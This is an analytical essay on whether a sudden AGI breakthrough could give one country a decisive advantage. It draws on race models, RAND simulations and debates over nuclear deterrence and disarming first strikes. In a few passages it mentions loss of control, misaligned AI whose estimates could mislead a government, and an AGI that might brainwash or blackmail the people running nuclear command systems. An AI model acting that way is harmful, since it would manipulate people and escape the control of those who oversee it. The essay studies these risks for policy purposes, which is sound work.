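### Acceleration and Kokotajlo's argument

A short lead could matter much more if the breakthrough speeds up research. Suppose a country makes a discovery four months before its rival, and its AI research then runs at ten times the old speed. By the time the rival makes the same discovery, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. The rival can then move just as fast and stays about four months behind, but that gap now equals about three years of research at the old pace.

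In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo used similar reasoning to argue that one actor could gain a decisive lead even without a sudden jump. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a comparison he took from Christiano. He thought a 30-year lead would have let a great power take over the world at several points in the past 300 years. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years.

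One objection was that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can publish or hoard its innovations. Every project can use what others publish, so the leader needs only a larger private hoard than anyone else. He also argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought leaks would be much harder to prevent in a whole economy than in an AI project. He concluded there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a decisive advantage.

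In his illustrative scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. He considers 30 years sufficient, and six months would match that only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then. The scenario therefore supports his conclusion less than it seems to.

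Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the lead in time shrinks. When everybody innovates ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many private ideas to keep the same lead in time.

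The effect of acceleration therefore depends on who shares it. If research becomes ten times as fast for the leader alone, a four-month lead produces 40 months of progress at the old pace, but if everyone speeds up that much, the rival covers the same four-month gap in 12 days. Kokotajlo's correction is a strong objection to the claim that a lead would be decisive in a takeoff where many companies and countries contribute. It is weaker against a surprise breakthrough, because at first only the discoverer would benefit from the acceleration.

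Even after the correction, he thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also reported that Christiano considered such a lead plausible for a major country, but not for a smaller actor such as a company. Others doubt that arriving first would allow domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that if AI gives no decisive advantage, the countries that lose the race may catch up in time.

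### RAND's simulations of a compounding lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma examines when an early lead in AGI would grow by itself. He calls a lead decisive if the gap keeps widening and the follower's available policies cannot restore the balance in time to matter. He measures the result by income and leaves open whether the leader could turn it into political or military power.

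The model follows two blocs, a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has faded, and while neither bloc is short of hardware, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The coefficient λx is negative if spreading knowledge helps the follower catch up, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. λz is always negative, because the follower tends to catch up in use. β measures the effect of wider use on the quality of the technology, and ρ measures the effect of better technology on how widely people use it. The gaps in technology and use close only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ.

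Suppose, for example, that λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so the gaps widen. A lead can therefore grow even if AI does not improve itself, as long as use and quality reinforce each other strongly enough. If λx is positive instead, the product of λx and λz is negative and the gaps always widen.

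The full model adds hardware, which limits how widely a bloc can use AI. The leader can buy hardware with its extra income. The model also varies how quickly investment responds to higher productivity. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in all production and that it does what its owners intend. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and initial advantages that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

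The gaps closed in about 21 percent of the runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the gap was still widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had little effect on how often the gaps closed. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

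The 51 percent figure depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 used this assumption. About 78 percent of the runs with the assumption reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. If self-reinforcement were given a one-in-ten chance, the same simulations would yield about 13 percent instead of 51.

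The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on how much of the speedup leaks to others. Sytsma reached it by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup after ideas spread. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. He offers these shares as simple assumptions, and nobody has measured how much of a secret speedup the leader would keep.

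Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the cases with self-reinforcing progress best, because in the others strong measures worked about three times as often as weak ones taken at the same point.

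Innovation proceeds smoothly in the simulations, so they leave out surprise. Sytsma acknowledges that a breakthrough could cause a jump that his equations do not allow. The discovery race includes chance but leaves out compounding. One can combine the two by assuming that the leader's AI pulls ahead by a factor of two each year until the rival makes the same discovery. If leaks raise the rival's rate of discovery to 2 per year, half of all leads end within about four months, with the leader at most 27 percent ahead. If nothing leaks and the rate stays at 0.2 per year, half of all leads last more than about three and a half years, by which time the leader is ahead by a factor of 11.

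## Whether a sudden lead would give decisive power

A country with much better AI than its rivals would probably grow richer and build better weapons. Dominating a nuclear-armed rival would be much harder, because the rival could still destroy its cities. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment scholars argue that even a country with a massive lead in AGI would be limited by a rival with a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends mainly on whether AGI could take that ability away.

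### How AGI might disarm a nuclear power

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner examined how rapid AI progress could make even a small initial lead decisive, according to the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026). The leading country would use its AI to speed up military research. If research went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at the old pace, which is less time than many weapons take to develop. At 100 times the old pace, the same lead would be worth 50 years.

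Such progress might make submarines easier to find. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on hard-to-find submarines as a central part of their nuclear deterrent. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that the following decade brings a century of progress. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States plans to build would then face, before its first deployment, technology fifty years beyond what its designers expected at the end of its service. The new sensors might use superconductors, which can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

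AGI might also find missiles carried on trucks by combining satellite images, radio signals and knowledge of their crews' habits. Better missile defences could then shoot down any missiles that survived an attack. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make this kind of attack practical. Such an attack would have to destroy almost all of an enemy's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. He would call the advantage decisive if a country could disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An American attack on China alone would not meet this demanding standard, because it would leave Russia's weapons untouched.

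A cyber attack could come sooner, because software doesn't need a factory. In 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans in the field. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The first problem is a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives one country a decisive advantage. Their example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many weaknesses that the victim could not strike back through cyberspace. The victim might still have its nuclear weapons, so the attack would not be decisive unless it also disabled the systems that control them.

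The second problem is a broader shift in military power that doesn't depend on any single weapon. AGI might help forces find their enemies more than it helps them hide, favour precise weapons over large numbers of cheap ones, or change how much commanders should control centrally. The country that adapted best would gain influence. Mitre notes that in past military innovations, the ability to adopt a technology mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first.

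### Fearon's reply

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by enabling either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely. He intends the argument to cover superintelligence as well.

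Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea's nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and America's much larger arsenal has not forced it to give them up.

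Fearon also objects to debates in which AGI can do anything that the laws of physics allow. No country could prepare for such a machine, and racing to build one would make little sense, since people could not trust even their own government with it. He therefore looks for limits on what AGI could do. If a general privately picks one of four routes by a random draw, no intelligence can do better than a one-in-four chance of predicting the choice before the order goes out. Wars also depend on so many small interactions that no computer could gather the information needed to predict their course exactly.

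Randomness protects plans better than it protects objects. A submarine on a random course is hard to predict, but an enemy whose sensors detect its hull directly doesn't need to predict its course. Randomness also doesn't help a general much if the enemy has enough drones to guard all four routes. Fearon's case against a disarming strike therefore depends more on two other arguments, that a leader could never test such a strike and that a rival has many other ways to deliver a bomb.

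A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended on the first try, against an enemy trying to deceive them. The leading country could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions that only a real attack could check. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

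If missile defences became much better, a rival could deliver bombs in ways that avoid them. It could smuggle small devices into the leader's cities along the routes that drug traffickers use, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters.

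### How good a first strike would have to be

A simple calculation shows how hard a disarming strike would be and where Fearon's argument could be weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and each has the same independent chance of surviving a first strike and then getting past the leader's missile defence. The table gives the chance that at least one warhead gets through.

| Warheads destroyed by the strike | No missile defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
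|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 99% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |

Fearon discusses attack and defence separately, and each looks hopeless alone. A strike that destroys 99 percent of the warheads still leaves a 95 percent chance that at least one gets through, and so does a defence that stops 99 percent of them. Combining the two reduces the chance to 3 percent. This supports Pimpale's (2026) argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead might be able to disarm its rivals without provoking devastating retaliation.

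But the 3 percent assumes that failures are independent. One missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads, and a flaw in a sensor's design could make the leader miss every submarine at once. If there were a 5 percent chance of a shared failure that let at least one warhead through, the total risk would rise from 3 to about 8 percent. The leader also couldn't confirm the original estimate, which implies that each warhead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. It would need about 30,000 consecutive successes in realistic tests to be 95 percent confident of a rate that low, and although it could test a single interceptor many times, it couldn't rehearse the whole attack.

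Cheap decoys make it harder to destroy a rival's launchers. If the rival hides 100 real launchers among 900 convincing fakes, an attacker with 500 missiles can strike only half of the targets, and about 50 real launchers survive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a more exotic attack, in which tiny drones block missile launchers by setting off small explosions, and concludes that it would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

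Some problems may also be too hard for any computer. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that one of them is the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Fearon largely agrees. If two sensors each report 20 vehicles, there are more than two billion billion ways to match one set of reports to the other. Efficient methods exist for matching two sets, but nobody knows one that always finds the best match among three or more. Geist and Alvin Moon discuss limits from computational complexity and physics more generally in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). Faster computers often help little against such limits. If each extra object doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle only about ten more objects.

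These results set limits on perfect solutions to the hardest cases, but engineers often find good approximate answers to such problems, and better sensors can make the problem easier by distinguishing real launchers from fakes. Geist's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AGI could find nearly all of a rival's weapons, which a disarming strike would require, than to conclude that it could never find most of them.

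An attack on the systems that command nuclear weapons would avoid the need to find each weapon. Fearon answers that countries already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them further. He adds that they could protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He would be surprised if no such method worked. That is a reasonable guess, and he doesn't claim to have solved the engineering problem. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the systems, but he thinks a country facing such an AGI would have even worse problems.

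He adds that damage to communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. This is less reassuring if the attacker already has a large nuclear arsenal, because it could fire its missiles while the victim's command system was down. But a country can prepare for the loss of its government. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the British state, and a cyber attack on London would not erase these letters.

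Fearon's reply is convincing against the claim that a sudden lead in AGI would quickly make a disarming strike safe, but it doesn't rule out such a strike after years of much faster research. His conclusion also depends on leaders finding even a few nuclear explosions in their own cities unacceptable. That seems right for most leaders in most circumstances, though an attacker might accept more risk than Fearon expects.

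### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A country that is safe from conquest can still lose a great deal. Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to wrestling, where strength decides, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a government's survival and its main territory, but they do little to protect interests that it would not risk a nuclear war to defend.

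Fearon accepts that a country that uses AGI first might seize marginal territory, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AGI could greatly strengthen its owner's conventional operations for a time if it removed every enemy intrusion from the owner's military networks while shutting down the enemy's networks, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides have AGI, he expects defenders to benefit more, because attackers have to cross open ground.

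Pruet and colleagues describe another way for a conventional advantage to appear suddenly. Moving supplies to a new port might look sensible until the twelfth step, when it leads to disaster. A planner who can see eight or even eleven steps ahead will fall into the trap, but one who can see twelve will avoid it and can set such traps for others. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a large difference on the battlefield. Real wars are less predictable than this example, so the traps would often fail.

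Economic dominance is the largest gap in Fearon's argument. He says that massive economic growth would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent, at least for taking territory. But North Korea, his main example, is secure yet poor and isolated. About half of Sytsma's simulations ended with the leading bloc a hundred times as rich as the other. A country that far ahead still could not safely occupy its rival's capital, but it could outspend the rival on allies, foreign bases, aid and research. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and they might have to accept the leader's terms unless a nuclear power would risk its own cities to protect them.

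A country might also use AGI to win people over without force. If it could quickly persuade huge majorities elsewhere of whatever it wanted, nuclear weapons would offer little defence. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. His main worry is that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, a danger that the leading country would face too.

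### Turning AGI into power

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, proposed five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It could raise economic growth and production, give one country more control over the world's information, create new military capabilities, lead to large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and have political effects that follow from the other four. Misalignment means an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

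Only one of the five parts of the CNAS framework concerns weapons, so Fearon's nuclear argument does not address much of it. Losing control of the AI could also hurt the leading country first. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to become far more capable within months, and its developers would then have the least time to check whether they could control it.

CNAS argues that AGI adds to a country's power only once it can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If an AI analyst costs more to run than a team of good human analysts, a government gains little from inventing it. After a breakthrough, the leading country would need enough computing power, factories, trust in the system, and time for its institutions to change.

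Computing power limits how many copies of the system can work at once. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million graphics processors (GPUs) for AI. If each of Mitre's million programmers needed one GPU, they would use about a fifth of these. If each needed eight, the country could run only about 625,000 programmers. A country with a sixteenth of America's computing power could run about 310,000 at one GPU each, or 39,000 at eight. Each copy might need well under one GPU, because a group of GPUs can serve many copies at the same time.

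Most of these chips belong to companies and already serve customers. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments measure how long they would take to redirect computing power to a national purpose once they decided to. In a crisis, a country with more chips could otherwise lose its advantage to one that could mobilise faster.

New weapons also have to be tested and manufactured. Suppose that a weapon takes four years to design, three to test and three to produce. If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total falls from ten years to 6.4. To fit a century of progress into a decade, as in the submarine example, AI would have to speed up experiments and construction as well. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of decisions about production and use, which involve people with conflicting interests. He thinks AGI's most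 important military effect could be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than any other's, and that success would depend more on politics and organisation than on AGI itself.

The leading country would also have to trust a system that nobody had used in war. People could check the proofs in OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts and find the sign error that led it to withdraw three of them, but a government could not check a plan to disarm a rival in the same way. It would have to rely on the estimates of an AI that might be mistaken or misaligned, and an error could lead to the loss of several cities. A new vaccine or piece of software would be much easier to verify, so civilian benefits may come well before any military use that requires great confidence.

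Institutions also take time to change. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military will depend mostly on how well the military absorbs the technology. He compared an unprepared force to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. A military that used AGI to write its existing reports faster would make a similar mistake.

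Even a military that succeeded might not get the political results it wanted. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a country with wonder weapons would still face important constraints on turning military capability into political outcomes. The United States overthrew the Taliban in a few weeks in 2001, but the Taliban returned to power twenty years later.

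### How surprise helps and hurts the leader

Surprise helps the leader mainly by leaving its rival less time to adapt. The countermeasures Fearon describes, such as stricter isolation of command systems, more decoys and new ways to deliver bombs, take time. Suppose that after the breakthrough, the leader needs F months to field a new capability, while the rival needs D months to discover the danger and another C months to counter it. The leader has an advantage for D + C − F months, or none if the result is negative. The following numbers are invented.

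| Capability | Leader fields it (F) | Rival discovers it (D) | Rival counters it (C) | Advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean sensors, built at today's pace | 60 months | 24 months | 24 months | No time |
| Ocean sensors, built by automated factories | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Cyber weapon | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |

The table suggests that surprise matters most when the leader can use its discovery quickly. A worldwide network of ocean sensors would take years to build, and a rival could notice the ships and factories. A cyber weapon could be ready before the rival had any warning. Such a weapon could also come well before AGI, because AI's abilities are uneven and, as Pruet and colleagues note, its cyber skills are improving rapidly.

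An article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI is a continuous technology with no single threshold that brings a decisive or permanent advantage. If that is right, a leader would gain many temporary advantages at different times, and rivals could respond to each. This seems to describe AI well so far, but it would be less reassuring if even a temporary advantage let the leader disable a rival's command system for a few hours.

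Surprise hurts the leader if its own government did not expect the breakthrough either. Its armed forces would have no plans for the system, no trained operators and perhaps no secure data centres to run it in. Mitre told the senators that finding military uses for AI requires enough computing power, the right networks and operators who can experiment with it. If a lack of preparation delayed the automated sensor network from 24 months to 36, the leader's advantage in the table would disappear. A rival that had prepared for AGI might even use a copied system sooner than the inventor used the original.

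The leader would also lose some of its surprise as it turned the breakthrough into power. Generals, engineers and contractors would have to learn about it, and a rival could see each new factory or data centre. Secrecy is even harder to maintain when coercing a rival, because the leader has to convince the rival that the threat is real. If the leader proved that it could enter the rival's command system, the rival would have good reason to disconnect that system and fix the weakness.

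## How the possibility of surprise changes the race beforehand

If a government believes that coming second would leave it with almost nothing, it may hurry simply because it cannot rule out that a rival is secretly ahead, even if the rival has made no breakthrough. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives an example from the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay the bomb for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues worried until the first test was over. The government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Germany never built one, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done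 nothing for the American bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

### Why a leader would hide its progress

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product. Each can build it with an old method or look for a new, faster one. Suppose the old method takes five years on average, while finding the new method takes two and a half years and finishing the product with it takes one more. Looking for the new method is then better, since it takes three and a half years in total.

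If neither firm can see the other's research, each becomes more suspicious over time. With these invented numbers, a firm that has seen nothing should put the chance that its rival already has the new method at 23 percent after one year and 32 percent after two. The chance never exceeds 40 percent, because a rival with the new method would probably have finished by now. A government with no evidence of a foreign breakthrough may therefore have good reason to take the possibility seriously, although nobody knows the real rates for AGI.

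The same example shows why the leader would keep quiet. Suppose firm A has found the new method and firm B learns of it. If B keeps looking for the method, it has a 14 percent chance of winning, because it must find the method before A finishes and then win an even race. If B instead builds the product with the old method at once, its chance is 17 percent. B should therefore switch, but it will do so only if it knows about A's discovery. If A says nothing, B keeps looking for the method and is less likely to win.

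In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm can still gain from disclosing a new method by patenting it and charging its rival for a licence. They find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large enough and the law gives enough protection to a firm that kept its discovery secret. Countries racing to AGI would be competing for a very large prize, and no patent office could make one government pay another for a licence, so they probably have more reason to conceal a breakthrough than the firms in the model.

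A leader might reveal its progress as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Companies also have commercial reasons to reveal their progress. In 2026, for example, OpenAI published proofs from an unreleased model, but it did not explain how it had built the model. This kind of disclosure may worry a rival without helping it much.

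Rivals can also infer less from a firm's silence as a race goes on. If firms reveal partial successes only near the start, as in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a firm that makes a discovery later will stay silent, just like one that has found nothing.

### How competition wears down safety

Suspicion matters most if a developer can go faster by taking less care. Most later work on this problem starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

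A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each additional win is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one race in n anyway and now has a higher chance of causing a disaster when it does. The gain and the cost balance when

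s = µ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this is greater than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80 percent.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the next by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing less than s − ∆, so overtaking is worth at most s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gives up if s is no greater than ∆/e, and the leader chooses a safety level of exactly ∆/e. If the two teams are level, ∆ is zero and the leader takes no precautions.

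In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with full enmity.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In this table, more knowledge never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. That pattern depends on the level of enmity. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56 percent when teams know only their own capability to 42 percent when they also know each other's. Complete ignorance is still the safest, with no risk of disaster.

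A team may not know its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues explain, AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is or which route leads to it. This is a fair description of a field in which someone might make an unexpected breakthrough. The breakthrough would end the discoverer's ignorance, and news of it would end everyone else's. In this model, that knowledge could make the race more dangerous whatever the new system could do. The most dangerous news would be that a rival had drawn level. But if everyone knew that a breakthrough had put one country far ahead, the race would become safer, because the leader could be careful and still stay ahead.

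### What luck does to these results

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, which is a strong assumption for research that nobody fully understands. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up, with two countries instead of n teams, but add luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, the chance that country 1 beats country 2 is

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, the result is a coin toss, and when m is very large, the better performer nearly always wins. If two countries are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent when m is 1, but to 73 percent when m is 10. Cutting corners is therefore hardly worth the risk when m is 1 but very tempting when m is 10.

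When two equally capable countries have full enmity and know each other's capabilities, the model gives a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is zero when m is 2 or less, 50 percent when m is 4, and 80 percent when m is 10. A gap in capability can reduce the danger. When m is 10, a gap of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 58 percent, and a gap of 1 lowers it to 18 percent.

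Learning about rivals' capabilities therefore leads countries to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety precautions drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' warning that information about rivals increases the danger holds mainly in the extreme case where luck plays no part.

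Decisiveness also depends on the kind of research. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is likely to be low when developers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. A race that depends on scale would then be fairly decisive, so governments that learned they were level might take large risks. If AGI depends on an insight nobody has had yet, knowing more about rivals should usually make the race safer. That benefit may not last once everyone knows which idea works, because the remaining engineering is much more predictable and the race could become decisive just as AGI gets close.

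The danger also grows if both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster. Each country's caution then protects both, so each has an incentive to rely on the other's caution rather than take precautions itself. The loser of a race to AGI seems likely to be able to cause a disaster, since it would still have powerful AI systems and might rush to use them.

### A disaster that both sides share

A natural objection to all this is that leaders would slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two countries can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, both countries lose D. The country that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

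leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so a country comparing leading with following can ignore it, however large D is.

Suppose that the prize V is 10, I is 1, π is one half, the follower gets none of the prize, and the harm from a disaster, D, is 20. Leading is then worth −6 and following −10, so a country prefers to lead even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 200, leading is worth −96 and following −100, so leading is still better by 4. In both cases, countries deploy if the prize is above 2, but they expect to gain from deploying only if it is above 22 when D is 20, or above 202 when D is 200. Tan calls the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region without discouraging any country from deploying.

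Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that decides against a first strike normally survives. A more destructive war makes striking first less attractive because a country can avoid that war by holding back, but holding back offers no such protection in the AGI model.

That result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose the rival deploys with probability q if the first country waits, and that both get zero if nobody deploys. When D is 20, waiting is worth −10q and leading is worth −6, so leading is better only if q is above 60 percent. When D is 200, q has to be above 96 percent. A worse disaster therefore does discourage racing once there is a real chance that the rival will hold back, which is a serious limit on Tan's conclusion. Secrecy can cause harm here because a government that cannot see its rival's programme has to guess q, and officials who plan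 for the worst will guess high, which makes racing look better.

The result also assumes that both countries would build equally dangerous systems. If the rival's AGI had a 90 percent chance of being safe, following would be worth −2 when D is 20, and the country should wait. But leaders often believe that a rival's system would be more dangerous than their own. If a government thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, the advantage of leading rises from 4 to 6 when D is 20, and to 24 when D is 200. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". The people most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to race if they trust nobody else to avoid it. Both sides can believe that their own system would be safer, though at least one of them would be wrong.

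Finally, the winner has to take nearly everything. If the follower kept 40 percent of the prize, a country in the example would be indifferent between leading and following. If governments believed Fearon's argument that a nuclear-armed country would remain safe from conquest, they would have less reason to take risks to come first, well before anyone has AGI. Tan assumes that AGI brings the winner near-total dominance, which is one of the more doubtful claims in this debate.

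### When racing defeats itself

Under the same payoffs, countries might prefer not to race at all. When D is 20 and the rival waits, a country gets 0 from waiting and −6 from leading. When the rival is certain to deploy, leading is better than following. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, so both mutual restraint and a race are stable.

If D is only 5, leading is worth 1.5 when the rival waits, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race and each is equally likely to come first, each expects to lose 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have been better off if neither had raced.

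*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when a race changes from one kind of problem to the other. As Tan summarises it, restraint becomes stable when the expected loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. In the example, the first-mover advantage is 4, so restraint is stable when D is 20 (an expected loss of 10) but not when D is 5 (an expected loss of 2.5). Tan's own model starts later, when the race is under way and each country assumes the other will accelerate. The two results are compatible, because a great enough danger can make restraint stable if countries agree on it early, but may not stop them once each expects the other to deploy.

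Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions behind the case for racing and working out what else follows from them. That case was gaining influence in Washington when they wrote, and in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman consider artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

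If both assumptions are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The assumption that governments are well informed rules out the first possibility. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size probably could not be kept secret. If rivals think they can win, the race must be close, so the country that started it might lose.

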